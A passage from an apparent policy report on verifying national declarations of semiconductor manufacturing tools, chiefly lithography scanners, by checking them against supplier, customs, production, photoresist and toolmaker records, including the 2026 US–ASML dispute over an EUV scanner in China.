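| Owner and holder | Leasing company D; Company B |
| Supporting documents | Export licence, invoice, customs entry, installation report, service log |
| Known gaps | No record of who moved the machine in June 2023 |

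Inspectors can use the serial numbers to match the entry to the maker's records, and they can check the other fields too. The old stage assembly should appear in the list of spare modules, and Warehouse C in the list of buildings. Inspectors will also want to know what else the warehouse holds. The service log should show no production while the machine was in storage.

### Secrecy and corrections

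Chipmakers will object that these entries reveal too much. A serial number and an address give away little, but a competitor could use a full list of tools and upgrades to work out how a fab makes its chips and how many it can produce. The agreement can leave out process recipes and let only inspectors see the detailed entries. The Bureau of Industry and Security already accepts comments on its rules in two versions, one confidential and one public. Scher and colleagues mention a closer precedent, the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union put the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms in a classified agreement.

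Domestic law could be a bigger obstacle. Patel and colleagues say that advanced tools send operating data to their makers' support staff, but that China's national security laws bar American companies from sharing this data with foreign parties. A state joining the agreement would have to change such laws or grant exemptions.

Some owners will have a more serious reason to stay silent. If a company obtained a scanner by evading export controls, declaring it would mean admitting the evasion. South Africa withheld its uranium shipping documents for much the same reason. The agreement should therefore bar governments from using declarations to prosecute past buyers and sellers. Export officials would dislike forgiving the evasion, but without that promise, illegally obtained machines are the most likely to go undeclared.

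States also need time to correct honest mistakes, such as South Africa's first figure for its HEU, which was too low. The 90-day updates that Scher and colleagues propose for chip registers would let states regularly add what they missed. For a tool declaration, a separate penalty-free period of perhaps six months would make the incentive clearer.

A state should not be able to use corrections to find out what inspectors know, as Syria may have done with its repeated amendments. Inspectors could keep suppliers' records to themselves until the correction period ends, so that a state deciding whether to add a scanner to its declaration could not tell if they already knew about it. The state should explain why it originally left out each item, and the first version of the declaration should stay on file. After the correction period, any undeclared machine that inspectors found would count as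 a discrepancy.

The agreement could also stagger its deadlines. Scher and colleagues consider this for data centres, with the largest due in the first 10 days and smaller ones over the next 30, but warn that staging gives states more chances to hide chips. The same risk applies to tools. Owners could use extra months to move or dismantle scanners, so those should be declared first. The long list of process tools could follow later.

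## Checking the tool list against import and supplier records

A state's tool list is easiest to check for imported machines. The seller, the shipper and the customs services of both countries all keep records of an imported scanner, and the importing state controls only some of those records. UNSCOM relied on foreign sales records in the same way to trace Iraq's growth medium.

Inspectors would combine the records in a tool balance:

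expected machines = imported new + imported used + built at home − exported − scrapped

The result should equal the number the state declared. The steps below cover imported machines, because checking domestically built ones requires evidence from the state's own toolmakers.

### From delivery lists to a remainder

Inspectors would begin with delivery lists from the makers of scanners (ASML, Nikon and Canon) and the main makers of process tools. Only a handful of companies would need to cooperate. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA hold 80–85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The market for immersion scanners is even more concentrated. In their American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres put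 ASML's share of shipments at 90 percent, so a check that left out Nikon could miss about one immersion scanner in ten.

The lists should cover every machine each company has sold worldwide. If a Chinese fab bought a used scanner from a fab in Taiwan, ASML's list of deliveries to China would omit it, because ASML delivered it to Taiwan.

Next, inspectors would match serial numbers on the delivery lists with those in the declaration. Comparing totals isn't enough, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In a hypothetical case, suppliers list 100 machines and the state declares 98, a difference of two. But if five of the declared machines are on no supplier's list, only 93 match, and seven delivered machines are unaccounted for.

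The five extra machines also mean that the suppliers' lists miss about 5 percent of the machines the state was willing to declare. The lists probably miss a larger share of any hidden machines, since a state hiding scanners would pick the ones with the fewest records.

Inspectors would then add used machines that came in through brokers, leasing companies and refurbishers, and subtract those the state can document as exported or scrapped. An export is fairly easy to confirm, because the machine should now be in another country, with an import record and an owner. Scrapping is harder to confirm, and a state might have to produce the frame, the lens or at least photographs of the serial plate. Inspectors would then investigate the remaining machines.

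### Supplier and service records

A shipment record gives a tool's model and serial number, the date, the buyer and the delivery address. No other source is as precise, but inspectors could not assume that companies would hand the records over. The House Select Committee on the CCP asked the five large toolmakers for their China sales data in November 2024. Three months later, its leaders complained that Lam had missed agreed deadlines (*Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research*, 2025). All five companies eventually cooperated, and the investigation took eleven months. Since an American committee had this trouble with an American company, an international inspectorate would need a legal right to the records.

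The companies also reported their data in different forms. Most sorted their sales using the US restricted lists of February 2025 and included known affiliates, but Applied Materials used the November 2024 lists and left affiliates out, so the committee excluded its data from several totals. One company reported by calendar year and the others by fiscal year. The committee says it assumed all the figures were accurate. For a tool balance, an agreement should prescribe one format and require serial numbers, which inspectors could also check against the machines.

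A shipment record gives little evidence of where a machine went after delivery. In a 2026 follow-up report, the House Select Committee on the CCP cites a letter in which members of Congress complain that American officials need Chinese permission to visit a tool, can wait weeks or months to get it, and then travel under escort.

Service records can fill some of this gap. ASML has about 10,000 customer support employees, keeps spare parts near its customers' fabs, and uses software to monitor the machines' performance. It also moves machines for customers, supplying engineers and renting out the special tooling. Each job should leave a record with a date and an address. If ASML's engineers repaired a scanner at one fab in 2021 and at another in 2023, the declaration should include the scanner's move between them.

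When a machine's service records stop, the owner may have hidden it, scrapped it, or hired someone else to service it. The House committee's follow-up report cites press accounts of Chinese fabs upgrading older ASML scanners with second-hand components and outside engineers.

Export controls have already cut off some of these records. McGuire testified that American companies stopped all maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs, both on site and remote, after the United States restricted it. Firms from allied countries kept servicing tools there, including at SMIC and Huawei facilities. So ASML's service records for a fab might be current while Lam's records for the same fab stopped several years ago. The proposed MATCH Act, which would also restrict ASML's servicing, might slow Chinese chip production, but it would cut off some of the best outside evidence of where the scanners are. A government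 that expects to negotiate limits on chipmaking should count that loss as a drawback.

### Export licences

A licence application names the goods, the seller and the intended user. A government holds it, so a toolmaker can't quietly revise it later. But the company may ship fewer machines than the licence allows, or none.

The House committee's licence data show how little one can learn from a count of licences alone. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to export to SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without action, and 32 were still pending. The data did not specify what the approved licences covered. A second toolmaker made 66 applications, most of which named many SMIC affiliates, so an approved licence would not identify the fab that received the tool.

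Many tools needed no licence. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion models, but most Chinese buyers could still order the older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7-nanometre chips. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two of the restricted models fell to zero. Inspectors who relied on licence records would have missed most of the scanners China was buying fastest.

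### Customs statistics

Customs services classify goods by a shared international code. Heading 8486 covers machines for making semiconductors and flat panel displays, and their parts. One subheading covers machines for making chips, so a scanner, an etcher and a wafer cleaner can all have the same six-digit code. Countries may add finer codes, but these may differ from one country to another.

Despite this, inspectors can learn something by comparing the exporters' figures with the importer's. If the Netherlands, Japan and the United States together recorded 500 machines leaving for a country that recorded 470 arriving (invented figures), the 30 need an explanation. There are several innocent ones:

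- A machine that left in December may have arrived in January.
- The exporter may have recorded Hong Kong as the destination of a machine that travelled on to the mainland.
- A scanner travels in many crates, and one customs service may count consignments where the other counts machines. According to McGuire, an EUV scanner needs three Boeing 747s.

Values often differ as well, because importers usually include freight and insurance and exporters usually don't.

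The comparison is probably most useful for finding trade that inspectors had not thought to ask about. If a country with no toolmakers has exported large amounts of chipmaking machinery, it may be a route for used or diverted tools, and inspectors could ask its brokers for serial numbers.

Trade statistics are often more complete for value than for quantity, but dividing the total value by a typical price gives a poor estimate of the number of machines, even in the best case. Fedasiuk and Torres value the roughly 90 immersion scanners that China bought in 2024 at $5–7 billion, or about $56–78 million each. If customs figures showed $6 billion of immersion scanners and nothing else, there could be anywhere from 77 to 108 machines, a range too wide to help in finding nine. In practice the total would also include cheaper tools and parts, and some sellers understate values to reduce duty.

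### Company accounts and refurbishers

Publicly traded toolmakers publish audited accounts that break down sales by region. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) cites the House committee's finding that China provided as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials'. McGuire puts the three big American companies' sales to China at over $20 billion, ASML's at over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron's at over $5.5 billion.

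Like customs values, revenue is a poor guide to the number of machines. ASML sold 418 lithography systems worldwide in 2024. China accounted for 36 percent of its revenue but, according to sales data ASML gave the House committee, bought 59 percent of the systems, or about 247. An estimate based on revenue share would have been about 150. The two shares differ because ASML's most expensive product, the EUV scanner, goes only to other countries.

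Counting orders instead of shipments can also put machines in the wrong years. Some toolmakers told the committee that sales to China jumped in 2023 and 2024 partly because they were then shipping orders from 2021 and 2022.

Toolmakers' published accounts are better for checking their delivery lists. If ASML gave inspectors a worldwide list of only 400 lithography systems for 2024, they could see from its published total of 418 that 18 were missing. A toolmaker hiding sales from inspectors would also have to mislead its auditors and shareholders.

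Records are weakest for used machines. ASML refurbishes and upgrades its customers' machines, so it can follow some of them from owner to owner, but brokers and leasing companies also trade tools without the maker's help. Their sales records would show who bought a machine, but might not show who is using it or whether the buyer resold it. Inspectors could also trace machines from their original owners. The worldwide delivery list gives the first fab for each serial number, and that fab's operator should know when it sold the machine and to whom. This is slow, but it seems feasible for immersion scanners because there are few enough of them.

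### What outsiders know about China's fleet

China is the obvious test case because it imports so many tools. The House committee found that it spent $38 billion with the five large toolmakers in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres used the committee's kind of data to estimate how many immersion scanners that included. They took ASML's worldwide total, 129, and multiplied it by China's share, 70 percent. The same method works for the other types:

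| ASML systems sold in 2024 | Worldwide | China's share | Machines to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 129 | 70% | 90 |
| Dry lithography | 245 | 64% | 157 |
| EUV | 44 | 0% | 0 |
| All lithography | 418 | 59% | 247 |

The worldwide figures for dry and EUV machines come from subtraction, but the rows agree closely with the total, which suggests that the sources count the same things. The immersion figure is exact if 70 percent is rounded to the nearest percentage point, because 90 is then the only whole number of machines that fits.

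The committee's 2026 report describes the 70 percent as China's share of ASML's DUV sales, but the original table gives that figure only for immersion scanners. Applying it to all 374 DUV machines would give 262, which is 15 scanners too many.

The size of the total fleet is much less certain than one year's purchases. Fedasiuk and Torres write only that China has "several hundred" immersion machines. Shilov's figure of 343 is more specific but hard to confirm from the published purchases. McGuire's figures for 2021, 2022 and 2024 add up to between 120 and 130. If China has 343, more than 200 must have arrived in other years or come from Nikon. That is plausible, since China took 45 percent of ASML's immersion scanners in 2023 and immersion machines had been on sale for over a decade before 2021. But an estimate like this could easily be wrong by twenty or thirty machines, and it contains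 no serial numbers. It could show that a declaration of 200 scanners was badly incomplete, but not whether a declaration of 335 was complete.

The committee's information about buyers would help inspectors more. Five companies under American restrictions, including SMIC's Beijing subsidiary and the memory maker YMTC, were among the top thirty Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. Inspectors could therefore compare what different suppliers delivered to the same fab. If Tokyo Electron had delivered fifteen tracks for immersion scanners to a building where ASML and Nikon had delivered no immersion scanners, the scanners must have come from another supplier or be in another building.

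Inspectors should trace tools by address and serial number, because customers' names change. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to Chinese companies that the United States had not yet restricted, but later did, rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that Lam shifted some business to substitutes for its old customers, though it does not allege any illegality. A search of Lam's records under the old customers' names would have missed those sales.

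The committee noted that one of the seven repair centres ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China. ASML had also applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two restricted chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. None of the applications the committee reviewed had been approved at the time. The repair centre matters for a baseline because it may hold spare modules, or whole machines awaiting repair, that belong to somebody else. The centre and the owner might each assume that the other had declared them.

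### Accounting for nine missing scanners

Suppose that suppliers' records, including those of used-machine dealers, show 400 scanners delivered to a state that builds none of its own. The state can document 12 re-exports and 8 scrappings. Inspectors therefore expect 380, but the declaration lists 371, all of which match a supplier's serial number. Nine are missing. All the figures in this example are invented, including the way the nine divide up:

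| Possible cause | Scanners | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived after the declaration date | 2 | Air waybills and customs entries |
| Listed twice by the supplier after a rebuild | 1 | Old and new serial plates, same lens number |
| Exported by a broker without telling the previous owner | 2 | Import record and machine in the new country |
| Stripped for parts and wrongly left off | 1 | Frame, lens and repair log |
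| Held by a university laboratory that did not report | 1 | Loan agreement and a visit |
| No explanation | 2 | None so far |

The late arrivals, the duplicate and the two exports should not have been in the expected count, so it falls from 380 to 375. The stripped machine and the laboratory's machine belong on the declaration, so the declared count rises from 371 to 373. That leaves a gap of two machines.

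A state hiding scanners could also use some of these explanations. The claim that a machine was sold through a broker is easy to make, and inspectors may be unable to disprove it if the supposed buyer has closed down. They should move a scanner out of the last row only when they have the evidence in the right-hand column, however plausible the explanation.

Inspectors can't treat a gap of two scanners in a fleet of 380 as a rounding error, even though it is only half a percent. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that one immersion machine could in theory make 2.4 million passes over a wafer each year. If a 7-nanometre wafer needs a dozen critical layers, each exposed two to four times, it uses 24 to 48 of those passes. Two scanners could then expose the critical layers of at most 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a year, with simpler machines handling the rest. Real output would be far lower, because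 scanners stop for repairs and much of the work fails, and the owner would still need the rest of a fab, but it could still be enough to matter.

### The June 2026 dispute over an EUV scanner

In June 2026 a dispute between the United States and ASML tested how much supplier records can settle when there is no treaty and there are no inspectors. According to a Bloomberg report that other outlets summarised on 19 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings that the US government believed an EUV scanner might be operating in China. The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV scanners to China since 2019.

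*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. ASML argued that moving an EUV machine unnoticed, let alone running it, would be close to impossible because the machines are about the size of a school bus, weigh about 180 tonnes, exist in small numbers and need constant servicing.

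After an April meeting with Lutnick, ASML had also prepared a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" for officials in Washington. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) describes its contents. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. It said it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

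Senior American officials, speaking anonymously, were not persuaded. They said they believed ASML was not acting in good faith and had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including specialised transport equipment, which ASML also denied. The officials declined to provide documents because the information was sensitive. They did not claim to have proof that an EUV machine was running in China, and the commerce department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about whether it had any. Gore-Langton notes that the United States had raised similar suspicions before without producing evidence, and that nobody knew why the issue had returned.

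Five days later, Liu (2026) reported in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some people in the industry had responded to Lutnick's concern with scepticism and even ridicule. Liu treats the lack of EUV as a continuing constraint on Chinese chipmakers. No evidence for the American claim appears to have come out since.

On the public evidence, ASML has a much stronger case than the officials about complete machines. Its argument about size is weaker than it sounds, because a 180-tonne machine is shipped in pieces, but running one without ASML's parts, software and engineers would be very hard. The claim about components is harder to judge. ASML denied shipping anything "specially designed" for EUV, while the officials referred to equipment related to EUV. If some part or transport frame suits both EUV and DUV machines, both sides could be accurately describing the same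 shipment.

### Proving that a machine is not there

Gore-Langton, borrowing from Bloomberg, describes ASML as having to prove a negative. Nobody can search all of China for a scanner, but ASML's document suggests a more practical approach: accounting for every machine in the world. If ASML has built exactly 340 EUV scanners for customers, and inspectors find all 340 outside China, none of them is in China.

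This depends on the 340 being complete, which inspectors could test in two ways without taking ASML's word. They could add up the EUV sales in ASML's annual accounts, including the 44 in 2024. They could also ask the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, ASML's sole supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics according to the House committee, how many sets it has delivered. Each scanner needs a set, so ASML could hide one only with Zeiss's help or a false account of what happened to a spare set.

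The 26 decommissioned machines would deserve the closest look. They are supposed to be offline, so inspectors can't rely on the alarm that a working scanner can trigger when it goes offline. For someone trying to get EUV technology into China, a retired machine in crates would be a better source than one TSMC was using. Inspectors should see all 26, or what remains of them, and check that the optics are still there.

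Even a perfect count would cover only ASML's complete machines, so it could not rule out a stock of EUV components or a scanner that China had built itself.

The problem is much harder for DUV. ASML has thousands of systems in customers' fabs, and hundreds of its immersion scanners are legally in China, so finding one there is not in itself evidence of a false declaration. Inspectors would have to show that each scanner in China is where it was declared to be, and that each one recorded elsewhere is actually outside China. Supplier records can make a large omission very hard to hide, but they are much less likely to rule out the omission of two or three used machines that passed through several owners before the agreement.

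### Trusting records held by a rival's companies

China might well refuse to let companies from the United States or its allies supply the evidence against it, because the toolmakers answer to governments that are trying to limit its chip industry. If a delivery list contained a false entry, China would be asked to account for a scanner it never received. The House committee's proposals would add to the suspicion. They call for toolmakers to fit location tracking where appropriate and to report machines' positions to the Bureau of Industry and Security when they suspect violations. This data would help inspectors, but a Chinese fab would see the tracking as a way to enforce sanctions.

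The United States has the opposite worry, so both sides could accuse ASML of bias. ASML earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China, which gives it a reason to be generous to its customers there, and American officials already doubted its good faith in 2026.

But the 2026 dispute also gives China a reason to accept such records. The main public evidence that China did not have an EUV scanner came from ASML, a company based in a country allied with the United States, and it contradicted the American government. Outside records help a state that has declared everything, because people who distrust the state give little weight to its own assurances.

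Several rules would make this check easier to accept. Toolmakers should send their lists directly to the inspectorate, which should not pass them to export officials. They should do so before seeing the declaration, so that nobody can adjust the lists to make it look incomplete. Once the correction period ends, the state should see the record behind each machine missing from its declaration and be able to answer with its own invoices, customs entries or the machine itself. A supplier's entry that nothing else supports should count only as a lead, since a real delivery normally leaves records with a shipper, an airline and a bank.

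The obligation should also apply to both countries, since Chinese toolmakers sell abroad too. The House committee reviewed reports that ACM Research, which it describes as a Chinese producer, had sold tools to a chipmaker with operations in the United States. If American inspectors may check China's list against ASML's and Lam's records, Chinese inspectors should be able to check the American list against ACM's. For now the exchange would be uneven, because China imports far more tools than it exports. As China's own toolmakers grow, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of its machines, and more of the evidence will come from companies under its control.

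## Checking the tool list against production records

Production records can reveal some of the machines that import and supplier records miss. If a fab printed more wafers than its declared scanners could have printed, it probably had undeclared ones. If a domestic toolmaker bought forty projection lenses, it probably built close to forty scanners.

### What one scanner can print

Each trip a wafer makes through a scanner is a pass, and a modern chip needs dozens of them. One scanner's monthly capacity is therefore:

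wafers per month = passes per hour × hours available ÷ passes per wafer

As an illustration, take a scanner that manages 250 passes an hour and is available for 80 percent of the 730 hours in a month. If each wafer needs 40 passes, the scanner can print:

250 × 584 ÷ 40 = 3,650 wafers a month

Published figures suggest that 250 passes an hour is slightly low. In their American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres give a speed of 275–330 wafers an hour for the immersion model that made up most of China's 2024 purchases. Their ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year assumes the slower speed around the clock, and the faster speed would raise it to 2.9 million. They do not estimate how much time scanners lose to maintenance and waiting, so the 80 percent remains an assumption.

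The number of passes per wafer is much less certain. A 7-nanometre wafer needs 24 to 48 immersion passes if the fab prints the less demanding layers on dry scanners, but at least 80 if it uses immersion scanners for everything. With the same 80 percent availability, the capacity of one scanner varies by a factor of four:

| Use of immersion scanners | Passes per hour | Passes per wafer | Wafers per month |
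|---|---|---|---|
| Critical layers only, two passes each | 330 | 24 | 8,030 |
| Illustrative case above | 250 | 40 | 3,650 |
| Critical layers only, four passes each | 275 | 48 | 3,350 |
| All 80 steps | 275 | 80 | 2,010 |

*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an *American Affairs* article on China's chip industry, estimates that SMIC has enough ASML scanners to make about 70,000 advanced wafers a month at its two leading fabs in Shanghai. At the rates in the table, that would take between 9 and 35 immersion scanners. Shilov estimated the Chinese fleet at 343. Most of the others presumably print memory chips and older designs, or sit in storage.

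Inspectors who looked only at AI chips could therefore miss hundreds of scanners. They need to add up the passes for every product that uses an immersion scanner:

scanners needed = sum over all products of (wafers × passes per wafer) ÷ passes per scanner per month

Verifiers should run the capacity test for the whole country as well as for each site. Patel and colleagues argue that export officials should treat Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because nobody can control where a tool is used after it arrives. A fab with suspiciously high output may therefore only be using declared scanners at a neighboring fab.

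### How many scanners the error can hide

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state declares 100 scanners but its production records imply that it needed 115. Before accusing the state of hiding 15 scanners, inspectors have to work out how far off the estimate of 115 could be.

The estimate combines four quantities, each with its own error. If inspectors know the passes per wafer to within 6 percent, the scanners' speed and available hours to within 5 percent each, and the number of wafers to within 4 percent, and if these errors are independent, the combined error is:

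√(6² + 5² + 5² + 4²) ≈ 10 percent

On a fleet of 100, that is a standard deviation of 10 scanners. Honest states would fairly often show a gap of one standard deviation, so inspectors would probably want two before treating the result as strong evidence. A state could then operate about 20 scanners in secret, and fully report their output, without clearly failing the test. The gap of 15 would justify questions but little more.

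Spare capacity can hide even more machines. If orders filled only 85 percent of the declared scanners' available hours, the state could attribute the output of another 15 undeclared scanners to the declared ones.

Collecting more data would help only with errors that vary at random. If errors were independent from month to month, averaging three years of records would cut a 10 percent monthly error to less than 2 percent. But inspectors who assumed 40 passes per wafer when the true number was 44 would make the same mistake every month.

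A better approach is to replace the estimates with counts from the scanners, which log the wafers they expose. If the logs are genuine, inspectors can compare the passes the declared machines made with the passes the fab's products required, without estimating speed or available hours. The state also can't use spare capacity to explain a mismatch, because an idle scanner logs no passes.

Inspectors can resolve most of the remaining doubt about passes per wafer by counting photomasks, the plates carrying the patterns that scanners project onto wafers. Each pass normally needs its own mask, even when two passes print parts of the same layer, so the number of masks in a chip's set is close to the number of passes. A mask set also identifies a product, so inspectors who found a set for a chip missing from the production records would have good reason to ask where the fab had made that chip. They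 can't infer production volume from masks, because one set can print ten wafers or tens of thousands.

Continuing the invented example, each improvement reduces the number of scanners that could escape notice:

| Evidence available | Combined error | Scanners within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of all four quantities | 10% | 20 |
| Scanner logs in place of speed and hours | 7% | 14 |
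| Logs, plus mask sets that fix passes per wafer to within 2% | 4.5% | 9 |

Even the best of these results is coarse compared with matching serial numbers, which can reveal a single missing machine. Inspectors could use this calculation for the capacity check that Scher and Thiergart propose, but it is better suited to catching a large omission or showing that a state's account of a small one makes sense.

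Upgrades can also distort the test. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* describes changes that include better wafer stages, optics, sensors and control systems. If upgrades made 100 scanners 10 percent faster, output would rise as if the fab had gained ten machines. Inspectors using the original specifications would then look for ten scanners that don't exist. Timing a few wafers through each scanner model during a site visit would prevent this mistake.

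### Scrap, rework and yield

After logs and masks have reduced the other errors, the largest remaining error in the example is the count of wafers. A fab knows exactly how many finished wafers it ships because customers pay for them. It may keep poorer records of the rest:

- wafers that broke or failed partway through, after using some of their passes;
- test wafers that engineers ran to adjust a machine or develop a new process;
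- rework, in which staff strip off a badly printed coating and expose the wafer again.

Like South Africa's uranium tails, these flows have little value to the operator but could determine whether the balance works. If a fab repeats 5 percent of its passes without recording them, the production records for a fleet of 100 scanners omit five scanners' worth of work.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters when inspectors start from chip sales. *Innovation under Pressure* assumes 30 good AI chips per wafer, so 3 million chips would need 100,000 wafers. At 20 good chips per wafer, they would need 150,000 wafers and 50 percent more scanners. Chipmakers guard their yields closely, and Chinese yields on advanced chips may be very low. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process yields as little as 20 percent.

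How a state would falsify its yield, scrap and rework figures depends on what it is hiding. If it has undeclared scanners and sells their output openly, it would overstate yield and understate scrap and rework to make the declared scanners look more productive than they are. If it wants to divert finished chips from a declared fab, it would understate yield and overstate scrap to explain why fewer chips came out. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on the records that would have to be false in each case.

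For future production, the agreement could require fabs to keep their scrapped wafers for a few months. Wafers usually carry an engraved identification mark, so inspectors could match a sample of the scrap to the records. Most scrap from past production will be gone, so inspectors will have to allow a wider margin of error for that period.

There can also be innocent reasons why chip sales exceed what the declared tools could make. Fedasiuk and Torres write that Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025, but that most of them came from wafers that TSMC made in Taiwan and Huawei imported before American sanctions took effect. Inspectors who assumed that SMIC had made all 800,000 would have greatly overestimated its production. *Innovation under Pressure* mentions rumours of a similar problem with some chips described as SMIC's 5-nanometre work. Opening up a sample of chips can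 often show which factory's process made them.

The capacity test can't detect a fab whose tools and output are both hidden. Suppose a state has 20 undeclared scanners in a separate building and sends their chips straight to a secret data centre. The declared scanners' output matches their capacity and the sales records contain nothing unusual, so the state passes. To find the hidden fab, inspectors would need evidence of what it had consumed.

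### Photoresist, gases and electricity

Photoresist, or resist, is the light-sensitive coating that a scanner prints on. A wafer normally gets a fresh coat before each pass, so the amount of resist a country uses depends on the number of passes:

passes ≈ resist used ÷ resist per coating

This calculation avoids several of the worst uncertainties in the capacity test. Inspectors do not need to know how many passes each wafer took, how many chips worked or how many wafers the fab scrapped, because scrapped and reworked wafers use resist too. They also do not need to know where the scanners are.

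At present, most of the records would also come from outside China. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James 2026) puts Chinese suppliers' share of the resist for immersion scanners at under 1 percent, so foreign sellers would have the invoices, as they did for Iraq's growth medium.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each coating takes 2 millilitres. A scanner making 250 passes an hour for 584 hours a month completes 146,000 passes, so 100 scanners would use about 29,200 litres a month. If foreign companies sold the country 35,000 litres a month, that would be enough for about 120 scanners. The extra 5,800 litres might be waste or stock, or might have gone to 20 undeclared scanners.

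Stockpiling can explain a surplus for a while, but resist deteriorates in storage, so a fab has little reason to keep buying far more than it uses. The least certain number in the calculation is the amount of resist used per coating, which varies with the resist and the machine that applies it. Inspectors could measure this at declared fabs, although a hidden fab might use resist less efficiently. A buyer could also obtain resist through a third country or develop a domestic supply before the agreement began.

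Inspectors can also check the tool list against orders for replacement laser parts. Immersion scanners use lasers whose parts wear out with use, so these orders indicate how much a state's scanners have run. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) says that Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for these lasers. If they supplied enough replacement parts for 110 heavily used lasers to a state that had declared 100 scanners, inspectors would want to see where the parts went.

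Speciality gases are less useful for counting scanners. Scanner lasers need small amounts of particular gas mixtures, but most of a fab's gas goes into etching and depositing films, and the amount varies by process. Blank wafers set an upper limit on production, since a fab cannot start more wafers than it has bought or recycled. But a surplus of blanks would not show whether the buyer used an immersion scanner or a much simpler one.

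Electricity records are likely to be the weakest check, even though they were valuable in South Africa. A fab's pumps, chillers and air handling run day and night to keep the cleanroom stable, so its power use depends heavily on the size of the building. A few extra immersion scanners in a large fab would be hard to detect this way. However, a building that its owner called a warehouse would be worth inspecting if it used as much power as a cleanroom.

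None of these checks is precise on its own, but they fail for different reasons. A false yield figure changes the capacity calculation without affecting resist sales, and stockpiling resist would not increase orders for laser parts. If three of the checks each indicated about 20 undeclared scanners, a state would have trouble finding one innocent explanation for all three.

### Scanners already built in China

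Public reports differ on how many immersion scanners China has built. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, described plans for about five scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with state-owned Shanghai Aishengna leading production. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five. In September the Financial Times, as summarised by TrendForce, gave a target of 12 by the end of 2026 but named a different company, Yuliangsheng.

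The two companies may be describing the same machines. Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, and corporate records show both companies at the same Shanghai address. If the machines are the same, 12 may be a newer target than five. If the programmes are separate, the two targets add up to 17.

There may also be machines from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older lithography company that has lent people to Aishengna and supports Yuliangsheng. SMEE reportedly told an industry exhibition in 2026 that its own 28-nanometre immersion scanner was in the final stage of customer validation. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that by November SMEE was moving a new generation of wafer-printing systems into volume production and said that more than 90 percent of their key components were domestic.

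Some caution about these announcements is reasonable. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who recalls the excitement over an earlier Chinese DUV machine but has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Exaggerated publicity could make an honest declaration look incomplete. If a company had promised 12 scanners and built five, inspectors who trusted the press would ask the state to account for seven machines that did not exist.

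The stock is small by any of these counts. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) contrasts the Chinese rate of five a year with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines are also less productive. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* cites an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was in 2004 and will take several more years to match ASML's productivity. Inspectors should therefore enter each Chinese scanner at its measured speed in a capacity test.

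However, these machines have the fewest outside records. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. A lorry could take one of its scanners from a state-owned factory in Shanghai to a state-owned fab across the city.

The problem is already larger for other process tools, because Chinese companies are much further ahead in etching and deposition than in lithography. *Innovation under Pressure* projects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab could operate with half of its tools made in China. Foreign delivery lists would not cover that half of the fab's declaration.

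### Checking a toolmaker's books

A baseline has to include machines that a toolmaker finished before the declaration date, whether or not it has sold them. Inspectors can start with the company's own balance:

machines built = delivered + in stock + dismantled or scrapped

Each term should leave different records. The production department knows what it built, the sales department knows what it delivered, and customers should have acceptance tests and installation reports. Inspectors can then look for the delivered machines in the fabs' declarations.

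Trial machines, like machines at a repair centre, could be left off both the sender's list and the recipient's. SMIC and Huawei, for example, are testing Yuliangsheng's scanners on their production lines. Prototypes are also easy to omit, because engineers may think of them as experiments rather than products. TrendForce reports that Yuliangsheng is developing several.

A company that wanted to hide machines could leave them out of its production, sales and stock records together, so inspectors should also ask its suppliers. Suppose a toolmaker reports building 30 scanners. Its lens supplier has delivered 41 lenses, of which 6 are still in the storeroom and 2 failed inspection. Its laser supplier has delivered 47 light sources, of which 9 went to existing customers as replacements and 5 are in stock. (All these numbers are invented.)

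lenses: 41 − 6 − 2 = 33

light sources: 47 − 5 − 9 = 33

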